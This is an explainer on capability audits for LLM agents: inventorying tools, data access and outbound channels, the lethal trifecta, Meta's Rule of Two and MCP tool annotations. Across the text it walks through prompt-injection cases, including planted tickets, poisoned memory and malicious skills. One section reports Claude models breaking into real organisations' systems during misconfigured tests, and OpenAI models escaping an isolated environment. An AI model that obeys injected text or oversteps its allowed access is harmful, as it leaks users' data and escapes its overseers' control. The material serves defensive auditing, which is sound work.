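# Capability audits for LLM agents: listing tools, data access and outbound channels to find dangerous combinations

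## Why an agent's tools can be safe singly and dangerous together

A capability audit is a security check on an AI agent. The auditor lists everything the agent can read, reach and change, then works out whether those abilities together would let a stranger steal data or cause damage through text the agent reads. A tool that reads support tickets looks harmless, and so does one that sends email. But if one agent has both, along with access to customer records, anyone who can file a ticket has a chance of getting those records by email. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time will probably miss this risk and approve all three.

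### Agents, tools and sessions

An agent is a language model that can call tools and act on their results over several steps. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop, which *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools. When the model asks for a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop stops when the model answers in plain text.

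No programmer sets the order of an agent's tool calls in advance. The model picks each tool from its description, without seeing the code behind it, and *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice can change from one run to the next. Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant with three tools, which read incoming tickets, look up customer records and send email. A customer writes that a parcel is late. The assistant reads the ticket, looks up the order and emails back a delivery date. A different ticket would produce a different sequence of calls.

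Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent application, called the host, to programs that offer tools, called servers. In July 2026, the project behind the standard reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host opens a separate connection to each server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host.

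That arrangement protects the servers from one another, but it also means that the developer of an email server can't know whether the same agent reads tickets written by strangers. The tools' results are combined only in the host's conversation, so only someone with the host's view can judge whether the combination is dangerous.

A session is one run of an agent with one continuous context, which is all the text the model has in front of it. Anything the model reads early in a session can influence anything it does later. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) attributes this to a single planning channel, in which the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool definitions and the earlier tool results all have equal standing. MCP used to have its own "sessions", which concerned connections between client and server. The July 2026 revision removed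 them but did not change the model's context on the host, which is separate.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in content a model reads, such as a web page, PDF, calendar invitation or support ticket, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named the attack after SQL injection, an older technique in which someone types database code into the name field of a web form, for example, and the database runs it.

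Parameterised queries completely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database engine separately, so that the engine never runs the data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models can't be protected in the same way. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it. In a shop's support agent, for example, the shop's instructions, the customer's ticket and the result of a database lookup all arrive in the same sequence.

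Current models receive text with tags that mark system instructions, user messages and tool output, and their developers train them to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how several models represent these tags internally. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only the tags' effect. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening.

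Ye and colleagues found that role tags made almost no difference to whether text registered as reasoning in one open model. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability when the tags were correct, 83% when the tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, which contradicted the style. An attacker cannot write the tags but can imitate the style. Forged reasoning planted in prompts succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the experimenters rephrased it to keep the argument and remove the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most.

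Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the limit into mathematical form. Imagine a detector that inspects the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate any such detector can reach is

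½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector is still wrong one time in twenty, and the error vanishes only at 1. For single words the overlap is certain, because "send" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper representations, where a word has absorbed its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The probe results are decent evidence for that assumption, at least in the models that Ye and colleagues tested.

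The rest of the proof is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects the tool call, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding an attack. Therefore, nothing inside a model of this kind can guarantee that every attack is prevented. The result does not apply to controls outside the model, such as a separate program that decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

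A theorem about guarantees doesn't establish how often attacks work in practice, and the evidence on that has shifted considerably. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises an October 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attempts as they went. They got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. In a July 2026 test of Claude models that Anthropic commissioned, however, none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, wanted more independent confirmation of that result and described an attack through a malicious software package that he was not sure the defence could stop.

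A low injection success rate on 72 prepared scenarios is useful, but a patient attacker may find attacks that those scenarios don't cover. A capability audit therefore starts from the assumption that some injection will get through, and examines what the attacker could do then.

### The lethal trifecta

For theft, Willison gave the standard answer in June 2025. An agent is open to it when it has three abilities at once, a combination he called the lethal trifecta. The abilities are its legs:

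- Untrusted input (U): any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model. An inbox is a perfect one, since anybody can write to it.
- Private data (P): access to something the attacker wants and cannot otherwise get. Giving the agent such access is one of the commonest reasons for having tools at all.
- An outbound channel (O): any way of getting information to a place where the attacker can read it. Sending email is the obvious case, but loading an image from a web address will do.

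The shop's assistant has all three capabilities. An attacker opens a ticket about a late parcel and adds below the complaint that, for an address check, the assistant should look up the fifty most recent customers and email their details to an outside account. The assistant reads the ticket, which is untrusted input (U), looks up the customers' private data (P), and sends it to the outside account (O). Each tool works as designed, and the attacker needs no password or software bug.

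This theft required all three capabilities. If the assistant could read tickets and records but had no way to send anything out, the model might still have followed the ticket's instructions, but the addresses would not have left the shop's systems. Without access to records, it would have had nothing to send. If it had read only text from the shop's own staff, it would never have received the attacker's instructions.

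A very similar attack has worked on a real product. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison relays a demonstration by General Analysis against the MCP server of Supabase, a database service. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant's database access bypasses the usual restrictions on who sees which rows. An attacker's ticket contains instructions to read a table of secret integration tokens and post its contents as a new message on the same ticket, and the assistant may do so. If it does, the attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

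The outbound channel in that attack was a write to a database, so anyone skimming the tools for "send" or "email" would have missed it. All three parts of the trifecta also came from a single server, as they did in an earlier attack on GitHub's MCP server, where the agent could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and publish its changes. The functions of one product can therefore be as dangerous together as several products combined. More often, in Willison's account, users assemble the trifecta themselves from separate servers. Most vendors have fixed these holes in their own products when researchers reported them, but a vendor can't fix a combination that a user has put together.

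Some combinations of tools leak data even when the agent has read no text from an attacker. Santra and colleagues describe three tools that share stored state. The first reads an API key (a password for a program) and keeps a copy in the shared state, the second writes that state to a log file, and the third uploads the log to an outside debugging service. Each tool is unremarkable alone, but running them in that order sends the key to a company that never needed it. None of the tools' descriptions mentions that this could happen.

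### The Rule of Two and the argument over safe pairs

The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hijacked agent can do other kinds of harm. Suppose the shop replaces the assistant's email tool with a refund tool and has a human send the replies. The assistant no longer has an outbound channel, so the trifecta is incomplete. An attacker can still submit a ticket instructing the assistant to refund ten orders that the attacker never returned.

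Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers this case. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three, and cannot restart with an empty context partway through, should run only if a human approves its actions or another reliable check replaces that approval. Meta modeled the rule on one from the Chromium browser project, whose engineers avoid combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same piece of code.

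Property A is the same as U. Property C is wider than O because it also covers state change (S), the ability to alter a record, file or setting whether or not any data leaves the system. The refund assistant reads tickets, sees customer records and moves money, so it has all three properties and fails the rule. Willison welcomed the addition of state change because he had found that the trifecta left out some of the nastier consequences of prompt injection.

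Meta's post included a diagram of three overlapping circles. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the original version, in which each overlap between two circles was labelled "Safe" and only the centre was labelled "Danger". Willison objected to the label on the overlap of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things), because an agent with both abilities may do harm even if it has no access to private data. For example, if an agent summarises public web pages and can delete files in a shared folder, a web page could contain instructions that lead it to empty the folder.

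Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B means access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, because it can't access anything that matters to its user's security. Such an agent might run in a tight sandbox, cut off from production. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "Safe" to "lower risk".

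Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection. If people depend on the shared folder, it is a sensitive system, so the agent that can empty it had all three properties from the start. But one tool can then supply both B and C, so an agent may break the rule with just two tools, and someone has to decide which systems are sensitive. People easily leave sensitive systems out of the definition. Alhindi, checking a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers, restates the second property as access to private data and labels the tools accordingly. Under those labels, an agent that read suppliers' email and whose only other tool was a payment function would pass, provided the function returned nothing private. It would fail under Ayzenberg's reading, as it plainly should. An auditor does better to report untrusted input plus state change as a separate finding whenever the agent can change something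 worth protecting.

The other pairs are also only "lower risk". An agent with private data and an outbound channel but no untrusted input can still leak data by mistake, as happened with the API key. An agent with untrusted input and private data but no way to act can still give its user a false answer written by an attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation among the things the rule was not meant to cover.

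### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost. The compiler, the deputy of the title, was acting with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

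Hardy proposed that the user give the compiler an unforgeable token instead of a file name. The token would both identify the file and carry permission to write to it, so the compiler could never use its own authority when acting for the user. Computer scientists call such a token a capability, and Alhindi uses the word in this sense. In "capability audit", the word has its everyday meaning of something the agent is able to do.

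The shop's assistant is the same sort of deputy, because it holds the shop's authority over records and email and acts on text from strangers. David C thinks prompt injection is more like the confused deputy problem than like SQL injection, except that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He concludes that when a model's output decides which tools run, designers should assume an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct control of those tools. He also repeats a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An assistant that has just read a customer's ticket would then have no more power over the shop's records than the customer has.

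### What a capability audit takes in and produces

Santra and colleagues say the auditor's question is what an agent can "access, exfiltrate, and propagate", regardless of what its designers intended or what anyone has seen it do so far. Even gathering the information to answer this takes work because, according to Alhindi, the permissions in most deployments are scattered across tokens, mounted files, network rules and framework code.

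The audit records all of that in a capability inventory, which lists the agent's tools, credentials, data sources, outbound channels and links to other agents. The auditor marks each entry U, P, O or S according to what it supplies. Tool descriptions are a weak basis for these marks because nothing ensures that a description matches the code. Santra and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends its contents out with every request.

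The audit produces a list of findings. Each finding names a set of capabilities that can be combined in one session, the harm they make possible, and the route from the attacker's text to that harm. The inventory for the shop's original assistant lists the three tools, a ticket queue that any member of the public can write to, a database login that opens every customer's record, and an email account that can write to any address. These are enough for one finding, because the queue supplies U, the login supplies P and the email account supplies O in a single session. The login entry may be the most useful to whoever has to fix this, since the login opens every customer's record and answering a question about a late parcel requires only one.

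## Building the inventory: what to list and where to find it

The auditor must first decide what to include in the system. Everything in a session shares one context, so the natural unit to audit is the session. It includes whatever can put text in front of the model, whatever the model can call, and whatever those calls can reach with their credentials. For the shop's support assistant, that means the program running the model, the ticket queue, the customer database, the staff wiki, and the people who can write to any of these. The payroll system is excluded unless one of the assistant's logins gives access to it.

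A software bill of materials (SBOM), which many companies already keep, lists the packages that make up a program but is little help here. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that an SBOM may show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether the agent can send outside email without approval. The paper scores several inventory formats on 16 things a reviewer might need, such as credential scope and approval rules. The SBOM covered one, the package list itself, while two formats for machine-learning models covered 1.5 and 2, and the paper's own format covered 14. Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 items, so their format's high score is no surprise, but the low scores are easy to believe because the older formats have no field for what a tool is allowed to do.

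### Configuration files and code

The quickest place to start is the host's configuration file, which lists the MCP servers the host will connect to. The entry for a local server gives the command that starts it, with any arguments and environment variables, and those variables sometimes contain passwords or API keys. Each host keeps this file in a different place, but Snyk's *Agent Scan*, a command-line scanner, searches the known locations for 13 agent applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code.

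*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes Agent Audit, a scanner that parses nine configuration formats and flags risky entries, such as a server with overly broad access to files or one that requires no authentication. It also reads source code, which matters for a company's own agent because the developers may have written the tools directly into the code, leaving no configuration file to find. The scanner recognises 12 patterns that Python frameworks use to mark a function as a tool.

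In a test on 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Of two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11. Zhang and colleagues assembled the samples themselves, and ten of the vulnerabilities were in MCP configurations, which the other two scanners treat as meaningless data. The result is good evidence that ordinary scanners skip the agent-specific parts of a system, but weaker evidence of how much Agent Audit would find in an unfamiliar codebase. Agent Audit mainly analyses Python and doesn't follow data from one function into another, so it could miss a tool that passes its input to a helper function that runs it as code.

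*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of places to look. The paper inventories an agent system called OpenClaw by going through its code, configuration files, dependency declarations, prompt templates, tool metadata and skill definitions, and then the settings for its knowledge sources and permanent storage.

### Asking each server for its tools

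The configuration file names the servers but not their tools, so the auditor sends each server a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name and the inputs it accepts, usually with a description. It may also include annotations, which are the developer's hints about how the tool behaves.

A list obtained this way can easily be incomplete. According to the Model Context Protocol's page on tools, a server may split its reply into pages, so the auditor has to keep requesting pages until the server stops returning a marker for the next one. A server may also offer different tools depending on the credential sent with the request, so the auditor should use the agent's own credential rather than an administrator's. With that credential, a server that follows the standard has to return the same list on every connection until the tools themselves change, but a malicious server may ignore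 this rule.

A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers themselves may share a name. The inventory should therefore record each tool with its server's address or the command that starts the server. Servers can also publish resources, such as files for the model to read. These are listed separately from tools, and a tool may return a link to a resource that isn't on the list.

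Agent Audit's `inspect` command automates much of this inventory. It connects to an MCP server through standard input and output, the usual link between a host and a local program, and collects the tool list. It then searches the tool descriptions for text meant to override the model's instructions, web addresses that could receive stolen data, and attempts to manipulate other tools. It also compares tool names across servers by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another, because an attacker may give a tool almost the same name as a trusted one. The command doesn't call any of the tools, so running it won't trigger destructive ones such as `delete_account`.

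The server program still has to run to answer. Snyk warns that its scanner starts each local server by executing the command in the configuration file, and a malicious program could do damage at that point. By default, the scanner shows the user the exact command and asks for consent before starting each server. Snyk recommends running untrusted servers in a container or a disposable virtual machine. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which a company with confidential tools will want to know before scanning.

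### What MCP servers leave out

Many hosts have built-in tools that no MCP server lists. The most important is a shell, which lets the model run commands in the operating system. It takes up one line in a tool list, but it can do whatever the account it runs under can do, including reading stored passwords and starting other programs. The auditor therefore has to list that account's permissions. Agent Audit checks for some of the most dangerous ones, such as administrator rights that need no password. The auditor should do the same for any tool that executes code the model has written, unless a sandbox confines it. For a browser, the auditor should list the sites it can open and, separately, any accounts it is logged in to.

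Skills are packages of instructions, often with code, that a host loads to teach an agent a particular job. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes recording each skill's name, version, declared permissions, dependencies, origin and content hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the files do. The auditor should also read the code. Li and colleagues installed a skill in OpenClaw that was registered as a weather service, but its code read sensitive local files, sent their contents to an outside address and deleted local resources.

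A machine may hold dozens of skills that a given agent never sees. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes skills that are merely installed from those that the host exposes or activates in a particular run. The audit covers the exposed skills, whether or not the agent has used them yet. The others are still worth listing, because a change of settings alone may expose them.

Retrieval stores and memory put text into the context without anyone typing it there. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which the host or a tool pulls relevant passages. Memory is text that the agent saves in one session and reads in another, so it can carry an attack between sessions. Li and colleagues disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule and got the agent to save it. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted the folder. The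 inventory therefore needs to show which sessions can write to a memory as well as which can read it.

The last items to list are credentials, network rules and other agents. The auditor records everything each credential permits, including permissions that no current tool uses. Network rules determine which outside machines the agent's machine can contact. Any other agent that this one can call has its own tools and credentials, so it needs its own inventory.

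### The record for each component

Each component gets one record with these fields:

- Name: the name the model sees, and the server or program that provides it.
- Origin: who wrote it, and where this copy came from.
- Version: a version number, or preferably a content hash.
- Credential: the account or key it uses, with everything that account or key allows.
- Data reached: what it can read.
- Writers: everyone who can put text into that data.
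- Destinations: where it can send or store something, and who can read it there.
- Approval: whether a person has to agree before it runs, and which program enforces that.

Who can write to each data source is the easiest item to forget, because access reviews normally cover who can read it. A ticket queue and a staff handbook may look identical to a database administrator, but any member of the public can write to the ticket queue.

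No standard defines these fields. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches a minimal entry for an MCP server, with its name, permissions (such as `read:/data`) and the date of its last security review. This entry doesn't record who can write to `/data`, so someone still has to find out. Dutta and Moharir allow a field to be marked "unknown", which is sensible because requiring every detail would tempt people to guess. An auditor should treat an unknown permission as granted until somebody checks.

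Suppose the shop rebuilds its support assistant so that staff send every reply themselves. The assistant now reads the ticket, looks up the customer, searches the staff wiki and posts an internal note with a suggested answer. Going by the documentation alone, the auditor would fill in the records like this:

| Field | `read_ticket` | `query_customers` | `search_wiki` | `post_internal_note` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
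| Origin | Helpdesk vendor's server | Shop's own code | Shop's own code | Helpdesk vendor's server |
| Version | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Credential | Helpdesk key | Database login | Read-only wiki account | Helpdesk key |
| Data reached | Customers' tickets | Contact details and orders of the customer who opened the ticket | Staff guidance | None |
| Writers | Any customer | The order system, in fixed formats | Staff only | Not applicable |
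| Destinations | None | None | None | Notes on the ticket, which staff read in a browser |
| Approval | None | None | None | None |

The assistant has no shell, browser, memory or skills, and it calls no other agents. According to the shop's network policy, its server can contact only the shop's own systems and the model provider.

A table is enough for four tools. For larger systems, Li and colleagues propose Agent-BOM (May 2026), which stores the inventory as a graph, that is, as a set of points, or nodes, joined by arrows, or edges. They define the graph of a system S as

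B_S = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the set of nodes, E the set of directed edges between nodes, and α a function that attaches security details to nodes and edges, such as how far to trust a source. The nodes form two layers. The static layer holds what exists before the agent runs: agents, code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds what happens in a particular run, from incoming text through goals, reasoning and decisions to actions and their results.

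The shop's assistant would be one agent node with a `loads_tool` edge to each of its four tools. If it could pass work to a refunds agent, a `delegates_to` edge would join the two. A program can then follow the edges to find everything connected to a given component, which soon becomes impractical to do by eye.

Agent-BOM was designed mainly for reconstructing an attack afterwards, which limits its use as an inventory. Its static edges connect an agent to its tools, but the edges for reading and writing data start from runtime nodes. Before the first run, the graph would show that the assistant has `query_customers` but not which records that tool opens, so the auditor would have to add this as a detail on the tool's node. Li and colleagues evaluated the format on four attack chains reproduced in OpenClaw, tracing each from its entry point to the damage. The test shows that the format can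 represent such attacks, but it doesn't measure how often the format would miss one. Li and colleagues also note that the graph will have gaps wherever a system keeps only coarse logs.

### Declared and effective reach

The shop's table so far lists only declared reach, which is what a component can do according to descriptions, policies and configuration files. Effective reach is what the component can do when tested from the agent's machine with the agent's credential. Auditors should base findings on effective reach wherever they can establish it.

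In Anthropic's security testing in 2026, the models' actual access differed seriously from their stated access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

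Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

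Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither it nor its partner, Irregular, knew about the open connection until a review in July. An inventory compiled from the prompts or from interviews with both companies would have listed network access as "none". Trying to load an outside web page from the test machine would probably have exposed the error. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths among the measures that would have helped find the problem sooner.

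Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour changed over the summer. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Under either explanation, the live internet belonged in the inventory because the models could reach it.

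Anthropic's search for affected runs started from an incomplete list. In July it reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. In August it came across another set that the search had missed, which included the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The rules Anthropic now sets for partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards can serve as a routine for checking what an agent can actually reach. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the test environment should by default connect only to the model's own API, with the API keys kept outside the environment, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision. Prompts should state limits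 as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and make no claims about what is connected. This avoids a false claim about access, but an instruction doesn't block traffic, so an auditor should list any open connection regardless of the prompt.

Testing shows only the minimum an agent can reach. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which no ordinary connection test would have revealed.

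An individual tool's description also may not match what its code does. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each description with the code behind it. They asked the model once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, then used a third query to settle any disagreement. On 400 real examples that people had checked, 96% of the tools this method flagged were mismatches, and it caught 97% of all mismatches.

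Shi and colleagues found mismatches in 1,907 tools, just under 10%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Most of these were errors about what the tool was for, often a feature that the developer had described but never built. About a quarter were effects that the description left out. One tool, described as a converter for local PDF files, uploaded each file to an outside service, so an inventory based on its description would have listed no destinations for it. Another placed orders on a financial exchange. Its description said the user would have to approve each order first, but the code contained no such step. This is why the approval field should name the program that enforces the approval. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

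Reading the code reveals many such cases, but some only show up when the program runs. *mcp-sec-audit*, the scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), both reads a server's code and runs the server. One deliberately vulnerable JavaScript server, which executes any code it receives, got a risk score of 0.0 when the scanner read its code and 65.3 when the scanner ran it.

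A few tests are enough to check the most important entries for the shop's assistant. The auditor first tries to open an outside web address from the assistant's server. The connection fails, so the auditor keeps the network entry and adds the test date. Next, during one customer's ticket, the auditor calls `query_customers` with the assistant's own login and requests another customer's orders. The tool returns them because its code doesn't limit the lookup to the customer on the ticket, and the database login can still read every record. The auditor changes the "data reached" entry from one customer's details to every customer's.

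## Deciding which legs each tool supplies

The inventory shows what each tool can read, change and contact. Before looking for dangerous combinations, the auditor has to work out which legs each tool supplies. One question settles each label:

- U (untrusted input): could an outsider write any of the text this tool returns?
- P (private data): would disclosure of what it returns cause harm?
- O (outbound channel): can an argument or a side effect of the call reach an outsider?
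- S (state change): does the tool alter anything?

An argument is a value the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as the body of an email. An outsider is anyone whose instructions the agent shouldn't follow. For the shop's support assistant, that means customers and the public. For a payroll agent, it could include most of the company's employees, since any of them might try to raise their own pay. The labels therefore depend on the deployment, and an auditor can't copy them from another audit of the same software.

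The inventory's "writers" field is usually enough to determine whether a tool supplies U, provided the auditor counts everyone who can write any part of what the tool returns. A calendar tool returns mostly times and room numbers, but a stranger who sends an invitation also writes its title, which has room for an instruction. File names and error messages also have room for one, but a delivery date doesn't.

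Private data includes more than personal data. It also includes passwords, unpublished prices and the amount below which the shop refunds without checking, all of which would be useful to an attacker. A public product catalogue isn't private data, because outsiders can already read it.

A tool can supply O even when its recipients are restricted. For example, a tool that can email only the customer who opened the ticket still supplies O, because that customer may be the attacker. Tools can also supply O through side effects that are easy to miss, as when adding an event to a calendar causes the calendar service to email the details to every guest, which many services do.

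The question for S doesn't measure how serious a change is. Adding a line to a log and deleting a database both count, so the auditor should note the possible damage beside the label.

The auditor labels each tool by the most it can do with its credential. A database tool that accepts any SQL command supplies S, even if the agent's prompt mentions only lookups. A read-only login would remove that label.

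### Tools with more than one label

A shared mailbox supplies both untrusted content (U) and private data (P). Anyone who knows the address can write to it, and it holds earlier correspondence that includes customers' addresses and perhaps a few password-reset links. An agent that can read the mailbox therefore has two legs of the trifecta from one tool, and any outbound channel adds the third.

A web fetch tool, which downloads the page at a given address, is both U and O. The page's text is untrusted input, and the address is an outbound channel because the model writes it. An attacker can plant instructions for the model to fetch a page from the attacker's site with a customer's phone number added to the end of the address. The attacker can then read the number in the site's request log.

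A shell can supply all four legs, because its commands can download a stranger's file, read stored passwords, upload them and delete the originals. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, describes a demonstration that used a malicious Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a local tool for running code. The event's description contained the attacker's instructions, and the agent carried them out with the code tool. According to the post, a shell built into the host would be just as dangerous.

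A shell loses the O and P labels when it runs in a sandbox with no network connection and nothing private inside. It keeps S, and also U if the sandbox contains files that outsiders wrote.

### What MCP's own annotations cover

The easiest labels to collect are those that servers supply. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let developers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. This table takes its definitions from MCP's schema reference and adds the audit label closest to each hint.

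| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Closest audit label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Absence of S |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something and not only add to it | True | Severity of S |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Severity of S |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of outside parties | True | U, O or both |

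`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only when a tool isn't read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data and interact with the outside world. But according to the March post, clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

`openWorldHint` merges U with O because it covers both where a call goes and what comes back. A developer should set it to true for a tool that only sends email (O) and for one that only reads a public forum (U). If two tools in a session have it set to true, the auditor can't tell from the hint whether they are two sources of untrusted text, two outbound channels or one of each.

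Reading `readOnlyHint` alongside it doesn't separate them. A web fetch is read-only in the standard's sense because it modifies nothing, but it can still send data out. The March post suggests that a client might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server, which for a web fetch would mean automatically approving an outbound channel.

A developer can also correctly set `openWorldHint` to false for a tool that returns an attacker's text. The schema reference gives web search as an example of an open world and memory as a closed one. But memory can hold text that an attacker planted in an earlier session, as Li and colleagues showed with their false maintenance rule.

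None of the hints indicates whether a tool can read private data (P). For example, a debugging tool might return a server's environment variables, which often include passwords. Because the tool changes nothing and contacts no external systems, an honest developer would set `readOnlyHint` to true and `openWorldHint` to false, which is the safest-looking combination.

A dishonest developer can set the hints to anything, because nothing in MCP compares them with the code. A tool that deletes files can carry a read-only hint. When the project reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that couldn't be trusted. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. The project compromised by calling all the annotations hints. Model Context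 Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July revision, still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The hints are still somewhat useful in an audit, because an attacker gains by making a tool look safe and has little reason to make it look dangerous. An auditor can add a label based on a hint from any server, but should have other evidence before using a hint to remove a label.

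Many servers provide no hints. Even MCP's own example server had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. That month, the project merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which set all four hints on every tool.

### Proposals to label trust and sensitivity

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open when the March post appeared. Three would add the hints `secretHint`, `trustedHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. The most important for an auditor is SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity (a SEP is a numbered proposal to change the standard). Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after their companies found gaps in the annotations while running MCP in production.

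SEP-1913 would label a tool's results as well as the tool itself. Morrow's summary, on the discussion page of the related proposal *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, malicious activity and the source of the content. Each item in a list of search results could have its own labels, and sensitivity labels would stay with the data when the agent used it in later calls.

This would be an improvement for a shared mailbox, since a colleague's message and a stranger's could have different labels. But the labels would exist only after the tool returned a result, so an auditor examining the system before it runs would still have to mark the mailbox U and P. The server would also still write the labels, so a malicious server could write false ones.

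For tools whose effects depend on their arguments, SEP-1862 would add a check before a call so that the server could describe that particular call. The server could then describe a file-management tool's call as read-only when it lists a folder and destructive when it deletes one. In an audit, the tool would still be marked S, because an attacker's text can influence which arguments the model chooses.

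Neither proposal is part of the standard yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists both as drafts. It sets up a discussion group, led by Morrow and Reichel, that can recommend changes but can't make them. The group's open questions include whether results should have annotations at all. For SEP-1913, kapil8811 has submitted an experimental Python library (*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*). It includes fields for kinds of sensitive data, such as financial details and credentials, and for the destinations of inputs and outputs. Those fields would match P and O much more closely than the current hints do.

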